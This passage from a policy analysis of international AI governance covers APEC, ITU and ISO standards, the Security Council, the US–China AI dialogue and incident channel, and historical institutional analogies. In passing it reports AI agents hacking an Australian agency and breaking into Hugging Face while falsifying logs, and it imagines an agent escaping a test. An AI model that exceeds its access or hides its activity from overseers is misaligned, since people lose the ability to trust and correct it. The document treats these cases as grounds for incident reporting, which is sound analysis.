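APEC has one advantage over the UN, which is that its members are "economies", a term that lets Taiwan take part alongside China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a forum on monitoring computing power would benefit from its presence. But APEC members avoid subjects that would force them to address Taiwan's status, and an agreement to track chips would be difficult to present as ordinary trade cooperation. WFTV's report from Shenzhen describes the group as "moving ever so slowly" towards its old goal of a Pacific free trade area. Since its members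 need decades to agree on tariffs, they are unlikely to agree quickly on data-centre inspections.

Vietnam will chair APEC in 2027, followed by Mexico, so neither the United States nor China will control the agenda in those two years. That may help a modest project continue despite a dispute between them. A shared list of AI-assisted scams would suit the group well, since members have already promised to fight online fraud and can warn each other about criminal methods while revealing little about their frontier models.

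### Standards without enforcement

Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's communications agency, normally settle technical standards by consensus, and a standard has no legal force unless a country writes it into its own law. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Houlin Zhao of China as head of the ITU in 2023, so both governments have had strong reasons to take the agency seriously.

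The ITU's work on AI is closer to testing than the G20's or APEC's. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, the ITU held a workshop based on benchmarking by its Study Group 21, according to Tanner and colleagues. A common benchmark would let testers in Beijing and Washington run the same tests, though not on unreleased models.

The ITU has also attracted companies. In July it helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Tanner and colleagues name no executives from Chinese companies, though their list is incomplete. American companies are evidently willing to sit on a UN agency's commission while their government rejects UN control of AI, but discussing internet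 access commits them to much less than opening their models would.

The other important technical forum is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies. The American one is a private non-profit and the Chinese one is a government agency. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Neither country has a veto, but one that was outvoted could ignore the standard, since using it is voluntary.

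The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and effects on people, keeping records, auditing itself and correcting what goes wrong. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it does these things. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are among the American companies with certificates, and China issued ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024.

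Here both countries adopted the same text on AI, and companies changed their practice because of it. But the text is a management standard, so an auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risks without finding out whether its newest model can help someone make a pathogen. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no foreign government receives the results. A central body could build on this work to set standards, but it would need other arrangements to test models itself.

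### The Security Council

The Security Council has far more legal power than any of these forums. Its decisions bind all UN members, and it can impose sanctions or send inspectors. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain) can veto it.

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put AI on the Security Council's agenda over an American or Chinese objection, although they cannot make the Council act. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the Council and repeated their calls for international cooperation on AI risks, according to the Center for AI Safety.

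The two governments were further apart that month than the two competitors. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more cooperation and attacked major powers that try to preserve a technological edge through monopoly. More than 20 countries signed an open letter calling for AI to stay under human control and for UN members to explore creating an international institution, but while their support may attract attention, it cannot overcome a single country's veto.

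Incidents may give the Council a more concrete subject. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June, the first known case of a rogue AI attacking such an agency. A similar attack on a military network or a hospital system could easily look like the work of a foreign state. The Council could hear the evidence quickly and ask the host government for an explanation. But the United States or China could veto a resolution requiring it to hand over logs if the agent came from one of its companies.

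The Security Council has ordered very intrusive verification before. In November 2002 all fifteen members, including the United States and China, voted to give weapons inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to sites in Iraq. The vote is no evidence that either country would accept such inspections on its own territory.

Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a better test, because it applies to every state. It requires governments to outlaw help for terrorists and other non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Both powers voted for it. They already wanted to keep such weapons from terrorists, and the resolution relies on states to report on their own compliance, without inspectors. A resolution on AI could likewise require every state to criminalise the use of AI to build such weapons. It might also require states to report serious incidents,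 though without checks this would depend on states admitting embarrassing facts.

### Do these forums survive because they ask little?

Much of the record fits the idea that the United States and China stay in the same forums because these forums require little of them. At New Delhi, Gyeongju and Shenzhen, both supported texts that left them free to act as they chose. China did not take part when the Seoul ministers took up thresholds and testing.

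But asking little of the two powers has not been enough to secure their acceptance. The Paris statement and the Safety Report imposed nothing, and the United States refused both. It also left the UN's voluntary arms register. A government can still object to a weak forum's language or host, or to what officials fear it may become. Any list of forums to which both powers belong is also subject to a selection effect, because it omits those that one of them has already left.

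A second problem with the hypothesis is that a government can belong to a forum without consenting to its texts. The United States rejected the Paris text but stayed in the summit series and endorsed the next summit's text. A government that can refuse each text separately has little need to leave the forum. This makes joint membership durable but a poor predictor of what the members will do.

Some forums have required more of the US and China and kept both as members. The clearest technical example is H.264, a video compression standard that the ITU wrote with ISO and IEC. Phones and web browsers in both countries use it. It is much stricter than a summit declaration, because a device has to decode the data exactly as specified. It needs no inspectors, because a manufacturer that departed from it would produce a phone that could not play other people's videos. The ITU's work on video standards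 continues in Study Group 21, which now also works on AI benchmarks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further still by requiring members to admit foreign inspectors, and the Security Council has strong powers. Low demands therefore explain only part of why both governments belong to these forums. They have also accepted demanding rules when breaking them brought no advantage, when they had already decided to give up what the rules forbade, as with chemical weapons, or when they could veto any use of the rules against themselves, as in the Security Council.

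Few of the hardest jobs of a central AI body meet those conditions. Either country could gain by cheating on a training limit, and both governments want more capable AI. A veto would reassure both powers, but it would also let them block inspections of their own developers, the ones an inspectorate would most need to visit. Standards for describing and comparing tests fit the conditions better, because American and Chinese laboratories both gain from understanding each other's results.

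Agreement is uncertain even in these forums. Some participants in the July 2026 discussion told Tanner and colleagues that the two countries might split over standards for AI agents. Agents from different companies will need common rules for identifying themselves and exchanging instructions, much as phones needed a common video format. If both countries adopted the same rules, investigators could more easily trace an agent that had broken into a foreign network. If they adopted incompatible rules, it would mean that they could not keep a common standard even where both would benefit from one.

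## The direct US–China dialogue

The United States and China also discuss AI in bilateral talks. These talks need no summit host or UN vote, but they have depended heavily on the two presidents.

### From Geneva to Washington

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), they discussed the technology's risks and ways to govern it globally. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

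In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check compliance. The agreement was still a step for China, which two months earlier had declined to sign the Seoul declaration on military AI, which contained a similar principle.

Sun writes that the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments, but Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that the two countries held no formal dialogue on AI for the next two years. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Xiao's research centre, CISS, which published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), has held talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019.

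Official talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which a Council on Foreign Relations commentary observed would exclude AI and advanced chips.

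In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in the United States for the eighth round of the countries' economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism at the meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said the talks also covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48.

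Trade negotiators meet often, so adding AI to their agenda gave the subject regular attention. It also exposed the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips.

### Two accounts of one agreement

On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. China published its own list of eight outcomes, which the Hong Kong news service etnet reproduced in *【習特會】中美達成八點成果共識，包括300億美元對等降稅安排、建立人工智能對話* (2026). AI is seventh on that list.

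| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
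| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreed term |

The two texts match closely in substance, and the main disagreement is about the name. Trump objects to the word "artificial" because it "means it's fake", he told reporters (CBS News). In November he said that Xi liked his term too. But Xinhua, China's official news agency, used "AI" throughout its English report of the agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and Chinese officials kept using it afterwards.

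The difference would matter if American officials came to use "super intelligence" for only the most advanced systems, rather than as another name for AI. A fairly ordinary AI agent with a stolen password could shut down a hospital, and the two governments might then disagree about whether the channel covered the incident.

Defining "incident" would prevent that dispute, but neither text does so. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the governments would tell each other. The White House did not say which agency would run the channel.

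Both governments quickly limited what the agreement could mean for global governance. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Beijing, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the mechanism reflected the narrower American focus on safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's Chinese service reports that Guo repeated China's usual call for a central UN role and did not say which country's approach had prevailed.

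### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September texts mention neither subject. Exchanging test methods would not give either country access to the other's models, but it would start the kind of cooperation between them that the network of safety institutes carries out without China. Bessent also indicated that the governments were still setting up the warning channel. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but that the countries should have no illusions about their differences (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)).

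Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and an "action plan", still to be drawn up, for the whole relationship. The White House had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The most specific result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. It is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is Bessent's description in a television interview.

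The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

No clear public record shows that the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Other meetings that month are better documented. On 12 November, officials, party representatives and scholars held a "political dialogue" in Beijing on relations in general (News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026)). The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video the next day, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and plans for a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech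 disputes linger*. Reports from the Shenzhen summit mention no similar date, delegation or follow-up for AI.

The leaders' conversation at the summit may have served as the round of AI talks. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had reported beforehand that the talks were likely to take place around or during the summit. Officials might also have met privately, or the round might have been delayed. The experts VOA interviewed would have settled for a modest result, such as a first exchange about recent incidents and each side's view of the risks. That exchange could have happened in private, but neither government has published evidence of it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

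### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Before Washington can warn Beijing, the company has to notice the breach and tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American incident practices of October 2026 are voluntary, so a company could still choose not to report such a breach.

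An honest company may also be slow to discover that its own agents caused an incident. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If a warning between the US and China had depended on that conclusion, it would have come about a week late.

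The government must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would bring earlier warnings, but possibly so many that officials would stop reading them carefully. With Chan's threshold, Beijing might not hear about an incident until after the hospital had closed.

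The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. With levels, they would not need a single threshold. For example, if an agent probed a foreign network and took nothing, technical staff might send their counterparts a note within a few days, while duty officers would send a message about the hospital attack within the hour. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

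One reason shared terms are hard to agree on is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Xi spoke about AI in Shenzhen, Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, referred to "security risks", while Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) referred to "safety risks". In English, "security" suggests an enemy and "safety" suggests an accident. Sisson sorts incidents into much the same two groups: unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI. An official who receives a warning urgently needs to know which kind of incident it describes, but the sender may not know yet.

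Someone competent has to handle the message. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing safety institutions or new regulators. The American centre for AI testing is an obvious candidate, but its budget is small and its leadership is unsettled. So far the Treasury has led for the United States, and the first AI talks took place under a mechanism run by economic officials. These officials can negotiate an agreement, but they would need help to read the logs of a runaway agent.

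A useful warning also discloses sensitive information. To protect its other hospitals, China would want to know how the agent got in, and the answer might expose a security hole that American intelligence agencies use themselves. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects such information.

The risk of disclosure can also delay warnings, whatever threshold the governments have agreed. Say a warning would be worth B to the sender if the other side would otherwise mistake the accident for an attack, and the chance of that mistake is p. If disclosure costs the sender C, it gains from sending the warning only when

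p × B > C

If B is 20 and C is 1, both invented values, the government should send the warning once the chance of a mistake passes 5%. If the message would also expose a valuable security hole, raising C to 10, the government should wait until the chance passes 50%. The two governments could lower C by agreeing on a short standard message that gives the time of the incident, the systems affected and the network addresses involved, but leaves out the model's design and the method of attack. They could also promise not to use the message for propaganda or to enforce export controls.

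Finally, the receiving government has to decide whether to believe the warning. A state that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Logs would be the obvious evidence, but the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. China might therefore want records from an outside party, such as the company that supplied the agent's computing power, and providing them would mean disclosing more.

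A hotline can also fail because the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods. It would have a better chance if technical staff used it regularly for small incidents, because a routine message is easier to accept than a sudden call from a rival country's minister. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They have not said which line would carry news of an AI attack of unknown origin.

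### Why both accept this format

The dialogue gives each government much of what it wants from an international forum. The United States does not have to face a UN majority or a secretariat that might expand its own role. China usually objects to exclusive groups, but this one includes it and gives it equal status with the leading AI power, which it could not expect in the institute network. Trump encouraged the view of China as an equal on 20 November when he portrayed the two countries as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

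The dialogue also requires few commitments. Neither side has transferred any authority, promised access to a model or agreed to pay for permanent staff. Each can publish its own account of a meeting, so they never had to settle whether the subject was AI or super intelligence. The same flexibility may have helped them reach the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. China agreed with Biden on a principle close to one it had refused to sign in Seoul, where the principle was part of a longer text meant for dozens of other states as well. The wording also differed, so the format was probably not the only reason China accepted one and not the other.

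Asia Times (2026) reports another explanation from Chinese state media and commentators, who say Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined China at a signing in Shanghai in July. But Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in May, so the signing could at most have made Washington keener to start.

Either government can leave the dialogue as easily as it joined. There is no treaty to withdraw from, so it can simply not propose a date for the next meeting, which is much how the Geneva talks ended. The current dialogue depends on the two leaders' rapport, and Trump has about two years left in office. It also grew out of the trade talks, so a trade dispute could end it sooner. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China threatened countermeasures over new American chip restrictions in the week of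 the Shenzhen summit.

### Could it lead to a wider body?

Supporters see the dialogue as a way to build trust. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Xiao wants the talks to manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable and institutional.

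An incident channel works only if each government gets prompt reports from its own companies, which requires a domestic reporting system in each country. Those systems would be the hardest part of a worldwide incident register, and they could survive even if the dialogue ended. If American and Chinese staff also agreed on terms and response levels, other countries could copy them. Incident reporting is therefore the most likely of a central body's four jobs to grow out of the dialogue. Common testing methods might come next if the exchange Bessent described takes place, but nothing in either government's account points towards inspections.

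The dialogue could also make a wider body less likely. Each power may want such a body mainly for warnings from the other, and if it can get those privately, it has less reason to accept a budget, votes and duties towards everyone else. China still asks for a central UN role, but it does not need to press hard for one while it can talk directly to Washington.

The dialogue excludes other states, though AI incidents also affect them. A US–China channel would not have entitled Australia to a warning about the OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government agency in June, even though the agent came from the United States. Washington could have warned Australia separately as an ally, but a country with poor relations with both powers might get no warning. The European Union or India might also refuse to adopt a threshold they had not helped write. The two powers could reduce these problems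 without adding members by publishing their definitions and promising to notify any country an incident affects.

The two governments can discuss an embarrassing accident more frankly in private. But outsiders cannot build on an agreement they have not seen, and if the public record stays as thin as it was in November, the dialogue will do little for anyone else. Private talks are well suited to the aim that Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, attributes to the United States, which is to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

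Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the dialogue's limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

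The November summit gives McGuire some support, since the leaders added a statement about military decisions and promised guardrails but published no procedure. This evidence is early, because the summit came only two months after the agreement. McGuire would look too pessimistic if the governments published a threshold for notification, or if one of them used the channel to report an accident at one of its own companies before the other government learned of it.

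## Ways to build a body when one power stays out

Governments have built international bodies amid great-power rivalry to work on nuclear weapons, climate change, collective security and development finance. Some failed because a great power did not take part, but at least one grew large without the United States.

### Nuclear control, 1946 and 1957

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Ten members of the commission approved the plan that December, while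 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of the steps in the 1946 Baruch Plan did as much damage as their content, because each side would have had to trust the other while at a disadvantage itself. An AI agreement that let the leader keep its advantage until inspections worked would have the same weakness. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 and was offering to give it up, whereas today's leader in AI has made no such offer and has a rival close behind.

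President Dwight Eisenhower proposed something smaller in December 1953, an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The Soviet Union resisted at first, then joined the negotiations, and both powers were founding members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Members could get materials, training and technical help, and the agency checked that they did not use these for military purposes. The superpowers kept their weapons programmes away from the inspectors, so they gave up little by joining. Belfield notes that the earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that a model agreement on inspections followed only in the early 1970s. China did not join until 1984.

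The IAEA's bargain, which offered help with reactors in exchange for inspections, is hard to copy for frontier AI. Most of the countries that accepted inspections had no bombs and wanted the help. The main countries an AI body would need to inspect are the United States and China, which need help with AI less than any other country does.

### Bodies that kept or lost a great power

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, scientists write the reports, but government delegates approve each summary line by line. Governments cannot easily disown sentences they have approved, and being able to fight over the wording gives them a reason to stay. Some content is lost in the process. In 2014, for instance, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary. The arrangement kept the United States in for 37 years, under several presidents who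 disliked climate policy, but did not prevent its withdrawal in January 2026. The method would also be slow for an AI panel, since the climate panel takes five to seven years to complete each full round of reports and developers release new AI models every few months.

The League of Nations began without the United States because the Senate refused to approve the treaty that created it. The absence mattered most after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The League imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because American companies could have replaced whatever its members withheld and partly because Britain and France were reluctant to antagonise Italy. The League's health work suffered less, since American experts sat on its committees and the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for it. In AI, China could not easily undercut sanctions the way the United States could have in 1935. It makes too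 few advanced chips to supply a country that everyone else had cut off, though it could offer open models.

The US and Chinese positions on the Kyoto Protocol on climate were connected. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The protocol set no limit for China, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions, so ratification by Russia, which had produced about 17%, became essential. Russia ratified only after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

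A similar clause in an AI treaty would be risky. If entry into force depended on shares of known computing power, any threshold above 25% would give the United States a veto, and any above 85% would give China one too. The comparison with climate is also misleading because emissions cuts in Europe help whatever the United States does, whereas careful European AI developers would not prevent a disaster caused by a careless American or Chinese one.

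The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. The United States had urged its allies to stay away, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank now has more than 100 members. It grew without the United States because other members could supply the capital and borrowers wanted the loans. An international AI body could also replace American money with money from other governments, but no other government could give it the access to American models that the United States could.

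### Start without one power and leave the door open

Belfield's plan, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, is a detailed design for a body that begins without China. He proposes four institutions:

- National regulators would require notice of the largest training runs, assess their risks and test the models.
- An International AI Agency would align these national rules. Safety institutes would test models and share data, governments would turn the results into common safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would check compliance, at first remotely and later with trial inspections.
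- A Secure Chips Agreement would reserve the newest chips for states that complied.
- An American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would gradually take over the largest training runs.

Belfield leaves China out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls, and allies' fears of espionage. He expects access to chips to remain a strong incentive because they become outdated too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. A state that later complied could buy them again. China would not join the shared training project, but the partners could send it edited risk assessments and test results. He also thinks many partners working together would have more trouble hiding a training run than a single government would.

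The chip side of this plan has advanced further than the safety side. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States signed a declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The reported terms include no safety tests, so a country could stay in the group without regulating its developers.

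The design suits Washington's export controls and its preference for choosing its partners, but it requires an American government that wants to regulate American developers, and the current one does not. It meets almost none of Beijing's conditions, and China repeated its objection to exclusive groups when asked about the November declaration. The design would attract China only by offering a route back to advanced chips, which the present controls do not offer.

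A plan to draw China in later by offering it chips would fail if China reached the frontier with its own, because the members would have little to offer. The founders could make late entry easier by publishing the conditions in advance, admitting Chinese experts to technical meetings, and promising to review the rules when China joined. They would have to do this early, while China still wanted the chips.

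A body could also start without the United States. WAICO already has the members for this, but it would need to add safety work, and it could not reach most of the world's known computing power.

### Keep two bodies and link them

Each power could keep its own camp if the two camps accepted each other's test results. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a laboratory's report on a product from another country without repeating the test. The camps would first agree on a test method, then approve laboratories on both sides and accept their certificates, with occasional repeat tests to catch cheating.

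Accreditation bodies from the United States and China have already joined an arrangement of this kind for ordinary laboratories, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Recognition is harder in security. The Common Criteria arrangement, under which governments recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, includes the United States but not China. In 2014 its members limited automatic recognition mostly to lower levels of assurance. Governments were evidently less willing to rely on foreign laboratories for the most sensitive products, and dangerous AI capabilities would be even more sensitive.

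*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes that when the great powers cannot verify each other's promises, a trusted, technologically capable middle power such as South Korea could certify AI systems and translate between the two sets of rules. Outsiders cannot fully see how an AI system works, so they have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to whoever runs the checks. States that belong to both camps, such as Kenya and Kazakhstan, could carry proposals between them, but certifying a frontier model takes much more technical skill than that.

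Repeat tests would be essential, because each side would be tempted to pass its own companies' models. Suppose a laboratory wrongly certifies five dangerous models, and the other side retests one in ten certified models at random. If a retest always reveals the error, the chance of catching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Retesting one in three raises it to 87%. There are few frontier models, so the other side could retest all of them if the developers of closed models gave permission.

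This design requires less of the two governments than a single body would. Washington would avoid a central authority, and Beijing would get equal status. The arrangement would break down if either power pressed the broker to take sides. Some participants in the July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues also feared that WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, would together harden the division of AI governance into two blocs. Recognition would reduce that danger only if it covered tests that both sides needed. One participant suggested that the UN could coordinate the separate institutions. The UN could arrange meetings between the camps, but could not make either accept a certificate.

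### Give a joint body one narrow job

A body with a single task gives each government less to object to. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. If an accident threatens to spread radiation across borders, the country where it happens must tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give them the facts they need to protect themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed the convention that September.

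An AI version could start as a small office that received notices of serious incidents and forwarded them to every affected country. That would extend the planned US–China warning channel to third countries. The founders would define what counts as an incident, name a contact in each government, and run exercises with invented cases before the office handled real ones. They could also require both powers' consent before the office took on another task, which would address the American fear that it might grow into a regulator.

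In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries called for shared reporting of serious incidents. Such reporting fits American interest in cyberattacks and Chinese support for incident response. An office that is outside the UN but reports to it might suit both governments, though neither has said so.

Chernobyl also shows a weakness in the comparison. Swedish instruments detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident, so hiding it was pointless. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave no trace of where it came from, and a government that expects to escape notice has less reason to report the incident.

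The most likely failure is that an office is set up but receives nothing. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the US–China notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. An office with more members would need the same domestic reporting as well as more trust.

### Let the two powers agree first

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. They would lead a coalition of other states from the start, and could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI development to the Council. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence of compliance, in addition to what the international inspectors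 found.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in August 1967, and other countries then negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. China joined only in 1992, and India never has, objecting that the treaty allows some states to have the bomb and forbids it to the rest.

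*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to make such a bargain early. While neither country knows who will develop superintelligence first, both might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a chance of getting them all. In the essay's example, a state prefers a certain 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them.

The argument depends on how much each state values a larger share. Suppose the value of a share s is its square root, so that each additional gain is worth less than the last. A certain 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country that puts its chance of winning at p should therefore accept any guaranteed share above p², which is 25% for a country that puts its chance at half.

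Overconfidence can make the bargain impossible. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, the smallest shares they will accept are 64% and 36%, which total 100%. If either is slightly more optimistic, no division satisfies both. President Trump's belief in a long American lead therefore makes a deal harder, even if he is wrong. Keeping the bargain is harder still because, as the essay points out, the winner will no longer have a reason to share.

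Smaller agreements could come first. Belfield recalls that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means that each superpower controlled itself, because the Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspections. The November 2026 understanding on military AI is even easier to accept because it requires no checks. But satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what it is computing, so checks that each side makes on its own would cover fewer promises about AI than they did about missile silos.

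The format of direct negotiation suits both governments, but the draft treaty's purpose does not, because the treaty would stop them from developing the most advanced systems. The two powers might therefore never get as far as admitting other countries. If they did, countries that had no part in writing the rules could reject those rules, as India rejected the nuclear treaty.

### Rely on scientists and a neutral host

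Scientists can meet even when their governments will not commit to anything. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including staff of leading American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore during a large machine-learning conference. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rivals might share, much as competing aircraft makers exchange safety information. Senior Chinese and Western scientists at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone further and called for red lines that outsiders can verify.

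A process like this could grow in stages. The scientists would choose a question, such as how to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. Laboratories in both countries would work on it separately and compare results at the host's site. The host would then offer the method to governments. This requires no inspections or transfer of authority, so it meets nearly all of both governments' conditions. The main exceptions are the conditions on export-controlled technologies and research with military uses.

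Technical agreement among scientists can settle little between governments. In the summer of 1958, experts from the American and Soviet blocs spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a system to detect nuclear tests, with about 170 land stations and ten ships. Their work narrowed the dispute, but the governments then argued for years over on-site inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside, but did not ban underground tests. AI scientists may have even less influence, because many of the best work for companies that decide what they can disclose.

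The host can also lose its neutrality. Singapore belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and signed the American declaration of November 2026, so Beijing might come to see it as a partner of Washington. Switzerland belongs to neither that network nor WAICO. It could use the AI summit due in Geneva in June 2027 to offer a permanent venue for scientific exchanges, if Washington and Beijing allowed their researchers to attend.

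### What middle powers can build

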